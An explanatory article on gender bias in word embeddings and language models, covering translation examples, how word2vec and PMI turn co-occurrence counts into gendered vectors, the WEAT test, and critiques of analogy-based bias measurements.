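# Gender bias in word embeddings and language models trained on text from a male-dominated world

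## What are word embeddings and language models, and what counts as gender bias in them?

Gender bias in language technology is the tendency of software that has learned from text to link some jobs and traits with men and others with women. The usual example is translation. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so a program that translates *o bir doktor* into English has to add a gender that the Turkish leaves out. Google Translate used to write "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse, as Johnson recounts in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020). In December 2018 Google announced that the doctor sentence would now return both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

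The pattern persisted after that fix. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm, 2024) still reports that Google translated the two Turkish sentences, entered together, as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." It describes the same pairing in Spanish, Russian, German and French. The 2018 feature handled whole sentences only from Turkish into English, and perhaps only one at a time, which would explain why it missed these cases. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, built 3,950 test items in six languages without gendered pronouns, including Persian and Finnish. Google Translate and a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 favoured male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones in sentences about leadership or professional success.

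Word embeddings and language models learned to associate doctors with men from their training text, not from a rule that someone wrote. Men appear in that text as doctors, engineers and managers more often than women do, partly because men held most of those jobs and partly because people wrote more about men.

### Corpora, embeddings and language models

A corpus is the body of text from which a program learns, such as a newspaper archive or a large part of the public web. Many older programs treated each word as just an entry in a numbered list, so "doctor" was no more related to "physician" than to "teapot". A word embedding instead represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which the software calculates from the words that occur nearby. One can picture the vector as a position in space. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post written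 when embeddings were the state of the art, describes each word as a point in 300 dimensions, with words of similar meaning at nearby points.

The best-known embedding software is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced at Google in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. It could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". To grade their vectors, Mikolov and colleagues wrote nearly 20,000 analogy questions of fourteen types, one of which consisted of man–woman pairs such as brother and sister. A good embedding therefore had to encode gender, but it also picked up unwanted associations with gender.

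Mikolov and colleagues expected their vectors to improve machine translation, search and question answering, and embeddings became a standard component of language software. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) put the number of papers on embeddings and their uses, from web search to the parsing of CVs, in the hundreds or thousands. They studied a word2vec embedding of three million English words and phrases that Google had trained on news articles. Anyone could download it, so a skew in it could carry over into every product that used it.

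A language model learns to predict the next word, or word-piece, in a text. Given "The doctor said that", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including "he", "she" and "they". Today's chatbots are language models. They learn their own internal vectors during training instead of using a finished embedding, and they recompute those vectors for each context. Word2vec, by contrast, stores a single vector for "nurse", whether the word refers to a hospital worker or is a verb, as in "nurse a grudge". Researchers can look for a stereotype directly in word2vec's stored vectors, but they usually test a chatbot by giving it many prompts and counting its responses.

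Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model computes probabilities for each next word-piece in a very large corpus, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. This produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever way the corpus makes likely and does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, preferences between rival answers, or rewards for meeting some standard. A gender pattern can enter at either stage, and post-training can also change a pattern learned in pre-training.

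### Gender by definition and gender by association

An embedding should place some words closer to "she" than to "he", such as "mother", which means a female parent. But nothing in the meaning of "nurse", a person who cares for the sick, requires a woman. Bolukbasi and colleagues based their work on this distinction between words with a gender by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and all other words, which they call gender neutral. An occupational stereotype is a link between a job and one gender that goes beyond what the job's meaning requires.

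A word embedding does not separate appropriate gender differences from stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues used software to generate 150 pairs of words that differ in the way "she" differs from "he", and ten American crowd workers judged each pair. At least half of the judges found 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half found a stereotype in 29, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". The same arithmetic that yields "queen" also completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

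The line between words that are gendered by definition and words that are not is also less clear than the examples suggest. "Grandfather" is male by definition as a noun, but not as a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, and "man" can also be a verb. The line also varies between languages. English "nurse" is neutral, while French writers must choose between *infirmier* and *infirmière*. Basque has no grammatical gender but has separate words for a female schoolteacher, *andereño*, and a male one, *maisu*. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) distinguishes lexical gender, which is a property of words like "father" or "waitress", from social gender, which includes the roles and norms that a society attaches to people. Most of the dispute over bias concerns words that have no lexical gender but pick up associations from social gender.

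### Four meanings of "gender bias"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four things, and a system can show one without the others.

"Gender bias" often means only a statistical association inside a model. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "nurse" may lie close to "woman" without bias, since it also lies fairly close to "man" and all three words refer to humans. A difference between the two distances suggests bias. People make such associations too. O'Connor (2021), in *Social NLP*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduces a 2018 paper by Rachel Rudinger and colleagues that opens with an old riddle: a father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "he's my son". Most people reportedly fail to see that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An association of this kind, in a model or a listener, does not by itself show that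 anyone has been wronged, or even that the model represents the world inaccurately.

Other studies test whether the association is stronger than the workforce share, which is the proportion of women or men in an occupation according to official statistics. Women held 19.3 per cent of executive positions in Turkey in 2020, so Caglidil and colleagues call a model descriptively correct if it assigns "woman" a lower probability than "man" alongside "executive". They add that most researchers instead take a normative view, on which software should not model stereotypes that threaten to perpetuate inequality. Even on the descriptive view, a translation program can misrepresent the workforce. It has to print one pronoun, and if it always prints the likelier one, the share of women among executives in its output drops from 19.3 per cent to zero.

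*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) compared translations from Basque with data from the Basque public employment service. Fifteen systems, including Google Translate and two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, translated 1,827 sentences into Spanish and French, where job titles usually show a gender. All the systems favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5 per cent of housekeepers in the Basque data, yet masculine forms appeared more than twenty times as often as that share would predict. Jobs with more women still tended to get more feminine forms. In Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

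It is hard to say how much of this is stereotype. As Murillo and colleagues acknowledge, Spanish and French also ordinarily use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so a masculine housekeeper may reflect grammar more than any link between housekeeping and men. Nurse is more informative because it was the only occupation that came out mostly feminine across several systems, despite the masculine default. Even then, the share of feminine forms was only slightly higher than the official share of women in the occupation.

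Another kind of gender bias is unequal treatment of otherwise identical people. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory then held 127 nearly identical student pages. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, a search engine that relied on the embedding would rank John's higher, because computer science terms lie closer to male names. They did not measure an actual search engine, but their thought experiment shows how to test for unequal treatment by changing only the gender and checking whether the outcome changes.

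Murillo and colleagues also ran a test of that form. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences about people, wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each, and compared how well the systems translated each version into Basque. Most of the differences were small and not statistically significant. Batua, a Basque translation service, did better on masculine sentences from Spanish, while NLLB, an open model from Meta, did slightly better on feminine ones from English. The fifteen systems thus translated sentences about women and men about equally well, even though they had made housekeepers male in the other test, and a single bias score for each system would have hidden the difference between these results.

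Gender bias can also mean a demeaning portrayal. Quartz's *Google Translate’s gender bias pairs “he” with “hardworking” and “she” with lazy* takes its example from translations of Turkish sentences with the gender-neutral pronoun *o*. The objection to that pairing is that it insults women, and no workforce statistic could settle whether it is accurate. Single words are weak evidence, though. Caglidil and colleagues describe a test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in which "lazy" was among the words most tied to men, while the words most tied to women included "beautiful", "gorgeous" and "petite". Flattering words can also do harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that a link between women and "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens the link between women and "professional".

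### Harm to whom, and why

A common scheme divides the harms into allocational and representational. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, define allocational harm, which other writers call allocative, as the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities such as credit or jobs. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A translation program that always turns the Turkish nurse into "she" does representational harm. A hiring program that marked down Mary's CV would do allocational harm, as would a lender's program that refused her a loan it would have granted John.

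Blodgett and colleagues used the scheme to sort 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them on embeddings. Many did not say what behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. About a third had no apparent ethical motive and were mainly concerned with system performance, and 16 per cent gave only a vague reason or none. Blodgett and colleagues quote researchers who warned of systems "scaling up social injustice" without defining the injustice. The sharpest mismatch concerned allocative harm, which involves resources such as jobs and money. Thirty papers cited it as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. This problem was especially common in papers on embeddings, which found a stereotype in the vectors and then justified the study by a supposed effect, for instance on the filtering of CVs, that nobody had measured.

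The figures describe the field as of May 2020, but the complaint is still a useful check on any claim of bias, including the one about the Turkish doctor. The harmful behaviour in that example is that the English translation adds a gender the Turkish does not specify. If the doctor is a woman, the translation gives readers a false statement about her. Readers who see the same pairing many times are also repeatedly exposed to the stereotype, whatever the doctor's gender. The false statement is easy to establish, but the effect on readers is an empirical claim about people that counting pronouns cannot prove. Blodgett and colleagues would not want researchers to drop that claim just because it is harder to prove. They argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language is one way beliefs about social groups pass from person to person.

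### Why most studies count only two genders

Stańczak reviewed 304 papers on gender bias in language software and found that most treat gender as a binary variable, largely for practical reasons. The usual measures start from word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and the official statistics used for comparison count women and men. Rudinger and colleagues, in the paper that O'Connor reproduces, used the categories female, male and sometimes neutral, and said this choice reflected the limits of their data. Murillo and colleagues also acknowledge that two categories fit the grammar of Spanish and French but leave out non-binary people.

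A test with only two gender categories leaves people out, and it also has no good way to score a model that writes "they" for everyone. Depending on the scoring rule, that answer may count as a tie, an error or missing data. Even when a test has a neutral option, its designers have to decide which neutral wording is right. Zahraei and Emami chose "one" because "they" can be singular or plural, so their reference translation of a Finnish item about a king and a queen ends "One is helpful and kind." Few English writers would put it that way, and a system that avoided "he" and "she" more naturally could still be marked wrong.

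## How does a stereotype get from sentences into a word's vector?

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near which others. If "doctor" occurs near male words more often than near female words across many sentences, that imbalance is enough for an embedding to place "doctor" nearer to "he" than to "she", even if the corpus never contains the sentence "doctors are men". How much of the imbalance ends up in the vector depends on how the software processes the counts.

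### From sentences to counts

The software moves a window along the text and records every pair of words that fall inside it. With a window of two words on each side, the sentence "The doctor said he would call" gives "doctor" three neighbours: "the", "said" and "he". Levy and Goldberg (2014) used a window of this size in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, on the English Wikipedia, which then held about 1.5 billion words. Wider windows are also common. Adding up these pairs across the whole corpus gives a co-occurrence count for any two words.

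These counts record how often words appear near each other, not who a pronoun refers to. "The doctor examined her" adds one to the count for "doctor" and "her", even if the doctor is a man. The counts for a job therefore reflect the gender of patients, clients and relatives as well as the gender of the people who do the job.

Suppose "doctor" occurs 900 times near "he" and 300 times near "she" in a corpus where "he" is twice as common as "she". The ratio is 3, but part of it is due to "he" being more common overall. Most words in that corpus, including "table" and "Tuesday", will occur more often near "he".

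Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance, given how common each one is. For a word *w* and a neighbour *c*,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

where P(w,c) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of *w* and *c*, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each word. A PMI of zero means that the two words meet exactly as often as chance would predict. A positive value means more often, and a negative value less often.

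Suppose the example corpus contains 100 million pairs and "doctor" appears in 20,000 of them, or one in 5,000. By chance alone, "doctor" would then appear in one in 5,000 of the pairs that contain "he".

| Pronoun | Pairs with the pronoun | Expected with "doctor" | Observed with "doctor" | Observed ÷ expected | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 2,000,000 | 400 | 900 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
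| she | 1,000,000 | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

"Doctor" occurs near both pronouns more often than chance predicts, as expected of a word for a person, but the excess is larger for "he". The gap between the two PMI values is log 2.25 − log 1.5, or about 0.41. The invented totals cancel out, so the gap also equals the log of the raw ratio minus the log of the pronouns' own ratio, log 3 − log 2. Correcting for the pronouns' overall frequencies therefore reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.5.

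Real corpora can be more lopsided than this one. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million occurrences of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English Wikipedia of April 2021, a ratio of almost 3.4. At that ratio, the same counts of 900 and 300 would give log 3 − log 3.36, or about −0.11, so "doctor" would lean slightly towards "she" even though it occurs near "he" three times as often.

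Whether that result is sensible depends on what one wants to know. PMI corrects for the general scarcity of women in the text and measures only what is particular to doctors. Valentini and colleagues regard the scarcity as a type of bias too, measurable by counting words, but distinguish it from differences in the contexts where men and women appear.

A system that predicts the next word doesn't correct for how common "he" is overall. If the texts that mention a doctor continue with "he" three times for every "she", the model that fits them best gives "he" three times the probability of "she". Levy and Goldberg found the same contrast between two ways of training embeddings. Word2vec's usual method approximates PMI, while a close relative, noise-contrastive estimation, approximates the log of the probability of a word given its context. With "doctor" as the context, the gap between "he" and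 "she" is 0.41 under PMI and log 3, or about 1.10, under noise-contrastive estimation. An embedding can therefore look almost neutral about doctors while a next-word predictor trained on the same text strongly favours "he".

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec learns its vectors without writing out a table of PMI values. It gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the middle word of the window and one for when it is a neighbour, and fills both with random numbers. Then it goes through the corpus pair by pair. For a real pair such as "doctor" and "he", it adjusts the two vectors to raise their dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For each real pair, it also draws *k* neighbours at random and lowers their dot products with "doctor".

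Levy and Goldberg worked out where this tug-of-war ends. Word2vec converts a dot product *x* into a probability that the pair is real, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each real occurrence pushes *x* up by 1 − σ(x), and each random one pushes it down by σ(x). The pushes balance when σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)), which equals e^x, matches the number of real occurrences divided by the number of random ones. "Doctor" and "he" occur together 900 times, and random drawing produces the pair about 400 times for each unit of *k*, so *x* settles at log(900/400) − log *k*. In general,

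$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

The second term is the same for every pair, so it cancels out in a comparison of "he" and "she". The vectors therefore have the same 0.41 gap as the counts.

The published software instead draws its random neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power of three-quarters, so it draws rare words more often than their raw frequency would imply. Levy and Goldberg note that PMI can take the same adjustment. In the example, the double frequency of "he" then counts as a factor of about 1.68 instead of 2, and the association of "doctor" with "he" rises from 0.41 to 0.58. In practice, word2vec therefore removes only three-quarters of the frequency effect, measured on the log scale.

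The equation also holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to fit every PMI value. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words makes a table of nearly 36 billion cells, which a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce. With one random neighbour per real pair, their training objective ended 31 per cent away from its best possible value at 100 numbers per word and 7 per cent at 1,000. Training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

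This compression makes embeddings useful because it gives words with similar neighbours similar positions, even if those words rarely appear together. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", which lie close together because both are cities that appear in similar contexts. "Nurse" can likewise move towards "she" by sharing neighbours with it.

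Indirect associations matter because counts of direct pairings can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Writers tend to leave out what readers will assume, which is a form of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Anyone who counted only those phrases would conclude that nurses are more likely to be male than quarterbacks are. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to "female", apparently because its other contexts outweigh the phrase "male nurse".

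### The gender direction

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\vec{u},\vec{v})=\frac{\vec{u}\cdot\vec{v}}{\lVert\vec{u}\rVert\,\lVert\vec{v}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports that random pairs of words in the Google News embedding from the previous section have an average similarity of 0.13. "Man" and "woman", which differ in gender but have almost everything else in common, score 0.77, and each is the other's nearest word.

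Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" removes most of what the two share and leaves an arrow from "he" to "she", which is the simplest version of the gender direction. A word's gender score is its position along this arrow, calculated as the dot product of the word's vector with the arrow scaled to length one. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this score is a fixed multiple of log(P(w|he)/P(w|she)) if the vectors reproduce the counts exactly and meet some further geometric conditions. For "doctor" in the invented corpus, this log ratio is log 1.5, or 0.41, as before.

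Nobody designed word2vec to represent gender along a line. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier shown that "man" and "woman" differ in the same way as "king" and "queen" when, for every other word, the ratio of its probability near the male term to its probability near the female term is the same in both pairs. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) suggest why real text should come close to meeting this condition. In their model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes that determine which words occur together. Analogies like king and queen follow mathematically, and the model agrees well with counts from Wikipedia. Nothing in the model separates definitions from stereotypes, so if "nurse" tends to occur near the words that distinguish "she" from "he", its vector shifts along the same line as the vector for "queen".

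In practice the arrows for different pairs are not parallel, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten of them, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten arrows. With ten random arrows, the variation would have been spread much more evenly across directions.

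They then checked the pairs against people's ideas of gender. Crowd workers supplied 100 words that are male or female by definition and 100 that they thought stereotypical, such as "sewing" and "football". Each word was assigned to "she" or "he", whichever was closer in the embedding. These assignments matched the crowd's for 92 per cent of the definitional words and 89 per cent of the stereotypical ones, so the embedding reflected stereotypes nearly as reliably as definitions. Using "female" and "male" instead matched only 75 per cent of the stereotypical words.

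### Occupations along the line

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared occupations along the direction between the vectors for "she" and "he". The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher, captain and architect. Doctor is on neither list, although its vector is closer to "man" than to "woman".

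Ten crowd workers also rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the embedding's scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this strong, but the ratings and scores still differ considerably on which jobs are more stereotyped.

A second correlation, 0.81, is between the Google News scores and those from another embedding, which a different program, GloVe, learned from a crawl of the web. GloVe also builds vectors from co-occurrence counts. The agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking of jobs is an accident of one news archive or one program. It does not rule out errors that both embeddings share, or show whether either ranking matches employment statistics.

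The effect is also modest. Across 327 occupations, the cosine between the job's vector and the combined gender direction averaged 0.08, ignoring the sign. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space would average about 0.05. So most of what the vector for "librarian" encodes is not gender. A small gender component can still change a ranking when everything else is equal, as in the thought experiment about John's and Mary's web pages.

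Gender can also connect two words that have no gender themselves. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although the job has no more to do with one sport than the other. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball", the similarity between them fell by 67 per cent. For "pitcher" and "softball" the change was about 1 per cent, which makes sense because a pitcher is a player in the game. A program that never handled a pronoun or a first name could still pick up gender through associations like the one between "receptionist" and "softball".

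### Scoring analogies

The software that produced Bolukbasi and colleagues' 150 "she" and "he" pairs needed no list of suspect words to start from. It gave each pair of words *x* and *y* the score

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(\vec{she}-\vec{he},\;\vec{x}-\vec{y}) & \text{if } \lVert\vec{x}-\vec{y}\rVert\le 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A high score means the arrow from *y* to *x* runs nearly parallel to the arrow from "he" to "she". The limit on distance keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, the best female partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is much more feminine than a typical word.

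The 29 stereotyped pairs among the 150 amount to 19 per cent. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, an earlier workshop paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), went further down the list, to 1,000 pairs. Ten crowd workers judged each pair. In 21 per cent of their judgments the pair reflected a stereotype, and in 32 per cent it made no sense as an analogy. All ten judges saw a stereotype in "surgeon" and "nurse", "carpentry" and "sewing", and the shops Home Depot and JC Penney. None of the ten saw a stereotype in 505 of the pairs.

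These percentages apply only to the pairs found by a search for the most gendered pairs in the vocabulary, so they do not mean that a fifth of the embedding is stereotyped.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists had already measured human associations that word vectors could be compared with. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and they sort faster when the categories that share a response seem to them to belong together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) built an equivalent for word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

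The test takes two sets of target words, such as science words *X* and arts words *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, such as male terms *A* and female terms *B*. Each target word *w* gets an association score, its average similarity to the male terms minus its average similarity to the female terms:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

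The effect size *d* is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, in units of the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher pools the target words and divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, which gives 12,870 divisions for sixteen words. The researcher then finds the share of divisions that give a larger difference than the original.

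Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Compared with eight female first names, eight male ones were closer to career words than to family words (*d* = 1.81). Science words were closer to male terms than arts words were (*d* = 1.24), and so were mathematics words (*d* = 1.06). The probability of a larger difference by chance was about one in a thousand for careers, one in a hundred for science and just under one in fifty for mathematics. The test also picked up a harmless association, with flowers closer to pleasant words than insects were (*d* = 1.50). Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested, and found substantially similar results with another corpus and embedding.

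The largest value that *d* can take is 2, so 1.81 is close to the maximum. The effect size for people on the career test was 0.72, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two. The standard deviation reflects differences between people in a human study and differences between words in WEAT, so the higher score doesn't show that the embedding is more sexist than people. The WEAT score is also relative, so a *d* of 1.24 for science and arts could arise because science words lean male, arts words lean female, or both.

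### Analogy searches cannot answer "doctor"

The analogies drew far more public attention than the association scores but have held up worse. The standard search solves "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" by finding the word whose vector is most similar to "doctor" and "woman" and least similar to "man". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, so it cannot return "doctor", arguably the unbiased answer.

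Nissim and colleagues removed the exclusion and reran the famous examples on the Google News embedding. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the exclusion in an appendix, explaining that the standard definition rules out words already in the question because the nearest word is often one of them. Their own scoring formula has a related limitation, since it gives a word paired with itself a score of zero. The formula's results also depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues applied it to "man is to doctor as woman is to" and got "nurse" with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. Tightening the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 changed "midwife"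 to "doctors".

An analogy search that can return words from the question is a poor test of fairness, because it often returns one of those words. When Nissim and colleagues allowed this on the standard analogy questions from Mikolov's team, accuracy fell from 71 to 21 per cent, mostly for this reason. "Man is to king as woman is to" then gives "king", because the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar that subtracting one and adding the other barely changes the vector for any third word. The search would miss "nurse" for the same reason it misses "queen", so its failure to return either word is weak evidence about whether the vectors contain that association.

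Zhang and colleagues used the same similarity to explain "homemaker". If the vectors for "man" and "woman" nearly cancel, the answer will be a word close to "computer programmer", and "homemaker" is one, with a similarity of 0.50. The search also turns "apple" into "apples", a pair unrelated to gender. Zhang and colleagues tried "man is to *x* as woman is to what?" on 550 such pairs. The search found the partner word for 22 per cent of them, and for 76 per cent of those where the partner was a plural.

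They conclude that the programmer analogy comes from word similarity, or perhaps noise, rather than gender bias. That seems too strong. The standard search adds a candidate's similarity to "woman" and subtracts its similarity to "man", so gender still affects which neighbour of "computer programmer" is chosen. Of all the occupations, "homemaker" was also the furthest towards "she" on the line from "he" to "she". But we can't separate the effect of gender from that of similarity using the analogy alone, so it is poor evidence of the gender bias it is famous for.

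Researchers add further distortion when they choose which results to report. According to Nissim and colleagues, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their searches backwards in the first version of a 2019 paper on racial analogies. They reported that "black" is to "criminal" as "Caucasian" is to "police", when the embedding had produced the reverse. Manzini's team had looked through lists of top answers for biased ones, and found some even though the query was wrong.

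### Changing the words changes the score

Association scores don't exclude any words as answers, but they depend on which words represent gender. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of the ten standard gender word pairs. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way, male or female, with all ten pairs. On average, 69 per cent of switches from one pair to another changed a profession's score by at least one standard deviation, measured over a large vocabulary.

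Small changes of wording had similar effects. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Replacing "gal" and "guy" with "Gal" and "Guy" left almost no agreement beyond chance about which professions were male. The scores also did badly on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits that Americans considered desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the cosine score's agreement beyond chance averaged 0.17. It reached 0.35 with "she" and "he" but was 0.07 with "woman" and "man".

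Given these results, one pair isn't enough to justify a confident statement about a single word, but the results are weaker evidence against the existence of a gender direction. The arrows for the ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, compared with zero for arrows between random words. A quarter of the professions fell on the same side for all ten pairs, while only about one in 500 would do so by chance. Some of the standard pairs are poor measures of gender, since "Mary" and "John" differ in more than gender. Zhang and colleagues found that neutral opposites such as "she" and "he" were the most stable, though not stable enough to trust on their own.

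WEAT averages over several words, which should help, but Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the choice of words can easily decide the result. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" was the more male of the two if the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female if they were "man" and "woman". The effect size, *d*, was at its maximum of 2 both times, because with one word in each target set the scores always differ by exactly two standard deviations. Comparing "dog" with "cat" also gave 2, from a difference in similarity of only 0.001. Caliskan and colleagues took lists of eight words from existing psychological studies, which makes such an accident much less likely and removes the suspicion that they picked words to suit the result. Even with these longer lists, a large *d* does not mean a large difference in the vectors.

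Some later studies that use the test account for this uncertainty. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) measures how close Japanese words for home, work and politics were to words for women and men in each year. It redraws the word lists at random many times, so that some words drop out and others count twice, and recalculates the score each time. If a result depends on one or two words, the scores vary widely.

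### Common words look male

Dividing by length in the cosine formula can distort measurements of bias when words differ in frequency, because the length of a word2vec vector depends on how common the word is. If a word's counts are perfectly balanced, its dot products with "he" and "she" are equal. But if "he" is more common than "she", their vectors have different lengths, so the word's cosines with them are unequal. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under the same idealised conditions as before, a balanced word gets a neutral WEAT score only if the male and female attribute words are equally frequent.

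They thought this rarely mattered for gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" occur about equally often in most corpora. Valentini and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia and found that "boy" and "girl" have similar frequencies, but "man" occurs almost twice as often as "woman", and the gap between "he" and "she" is much larger.

To test the consequences, Valentini and colleagues put all the words in Wikipedia in random order, five times. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes all its associations, including any with men or women. They then trained word2vec and GloVe on the shuffled text and measured gender in the usual way, with eight female and eight male terms. Frequent words scored as male, with large effect sizes for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words scored as female. The same pattern appeared in unshuffled Wikipedia and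 in the ready-made embeddings that most studies use.

A comparison between a common job title and a rare one can therefore show a gender difference that no sentence in the corpus supports. Words that are common in one large English corpus are usually common in another, so the effect may also have raised the correlation of 0.81 between the Google News and web scores somewhat, though nobody has shown by how much. The difference in PMI, calculated directly from the counts as in the doctor example, did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. However, it measures only direct co-occurrence, so it misses the indirect associations that pull "nurse" towards "she".

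### Which findings survive

The critics do not claim that embeddings are free of gender bias. Nissim and colleagues affirm that embeddings contain human biases, and Zhang and colleagues say that they object to the measurements. The evidence of bias is stronger for some words than for others.

Ethayarajh and colleagues provide the most useful check, because they measured the same words in the text and in the vectors. They replaced the cosine with a word's position along the gender direction, without dividing by the length of the word's vector, and averaged over the ten standard pairs. They then calculated what that position would be if a word2vec embedding of Wikipedia reproduced the text's co-occurrence counts perfectly. The calculation needs estimates of two constants, so the individual figures are approximate. Negative figures are on the female side.

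| Word or group | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words (average size) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 random neutral words (average size) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

"Nurse" and "housekeeper" are associated with women in the text, and much more strongly in the vectors. The gender association nearly doubled across the 68 stereotyped words but did not change on average for the random words. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to compression, which draws "nurse" closer to "she" than their appearances together would justify, because the two words occur in similar contexts. The same mechanism puts "Toronto" near "Melbourne", so training on text can strengthen a stereotype without any fault in the software.

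This measure also depends on the choice of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected "king" and "queen" to give nearly the same results as "man" and "woman", but Zhang and colleagues found that switching pairs moved 91 of 320 professions to the other gender's side. An average over ten pairs is safer than a single pair, and other evidence supports the result for "nurse". It was the second most female occupation in Google News, and all ten crowd workers recognised its pairing with "surgeon" as a stereotype.

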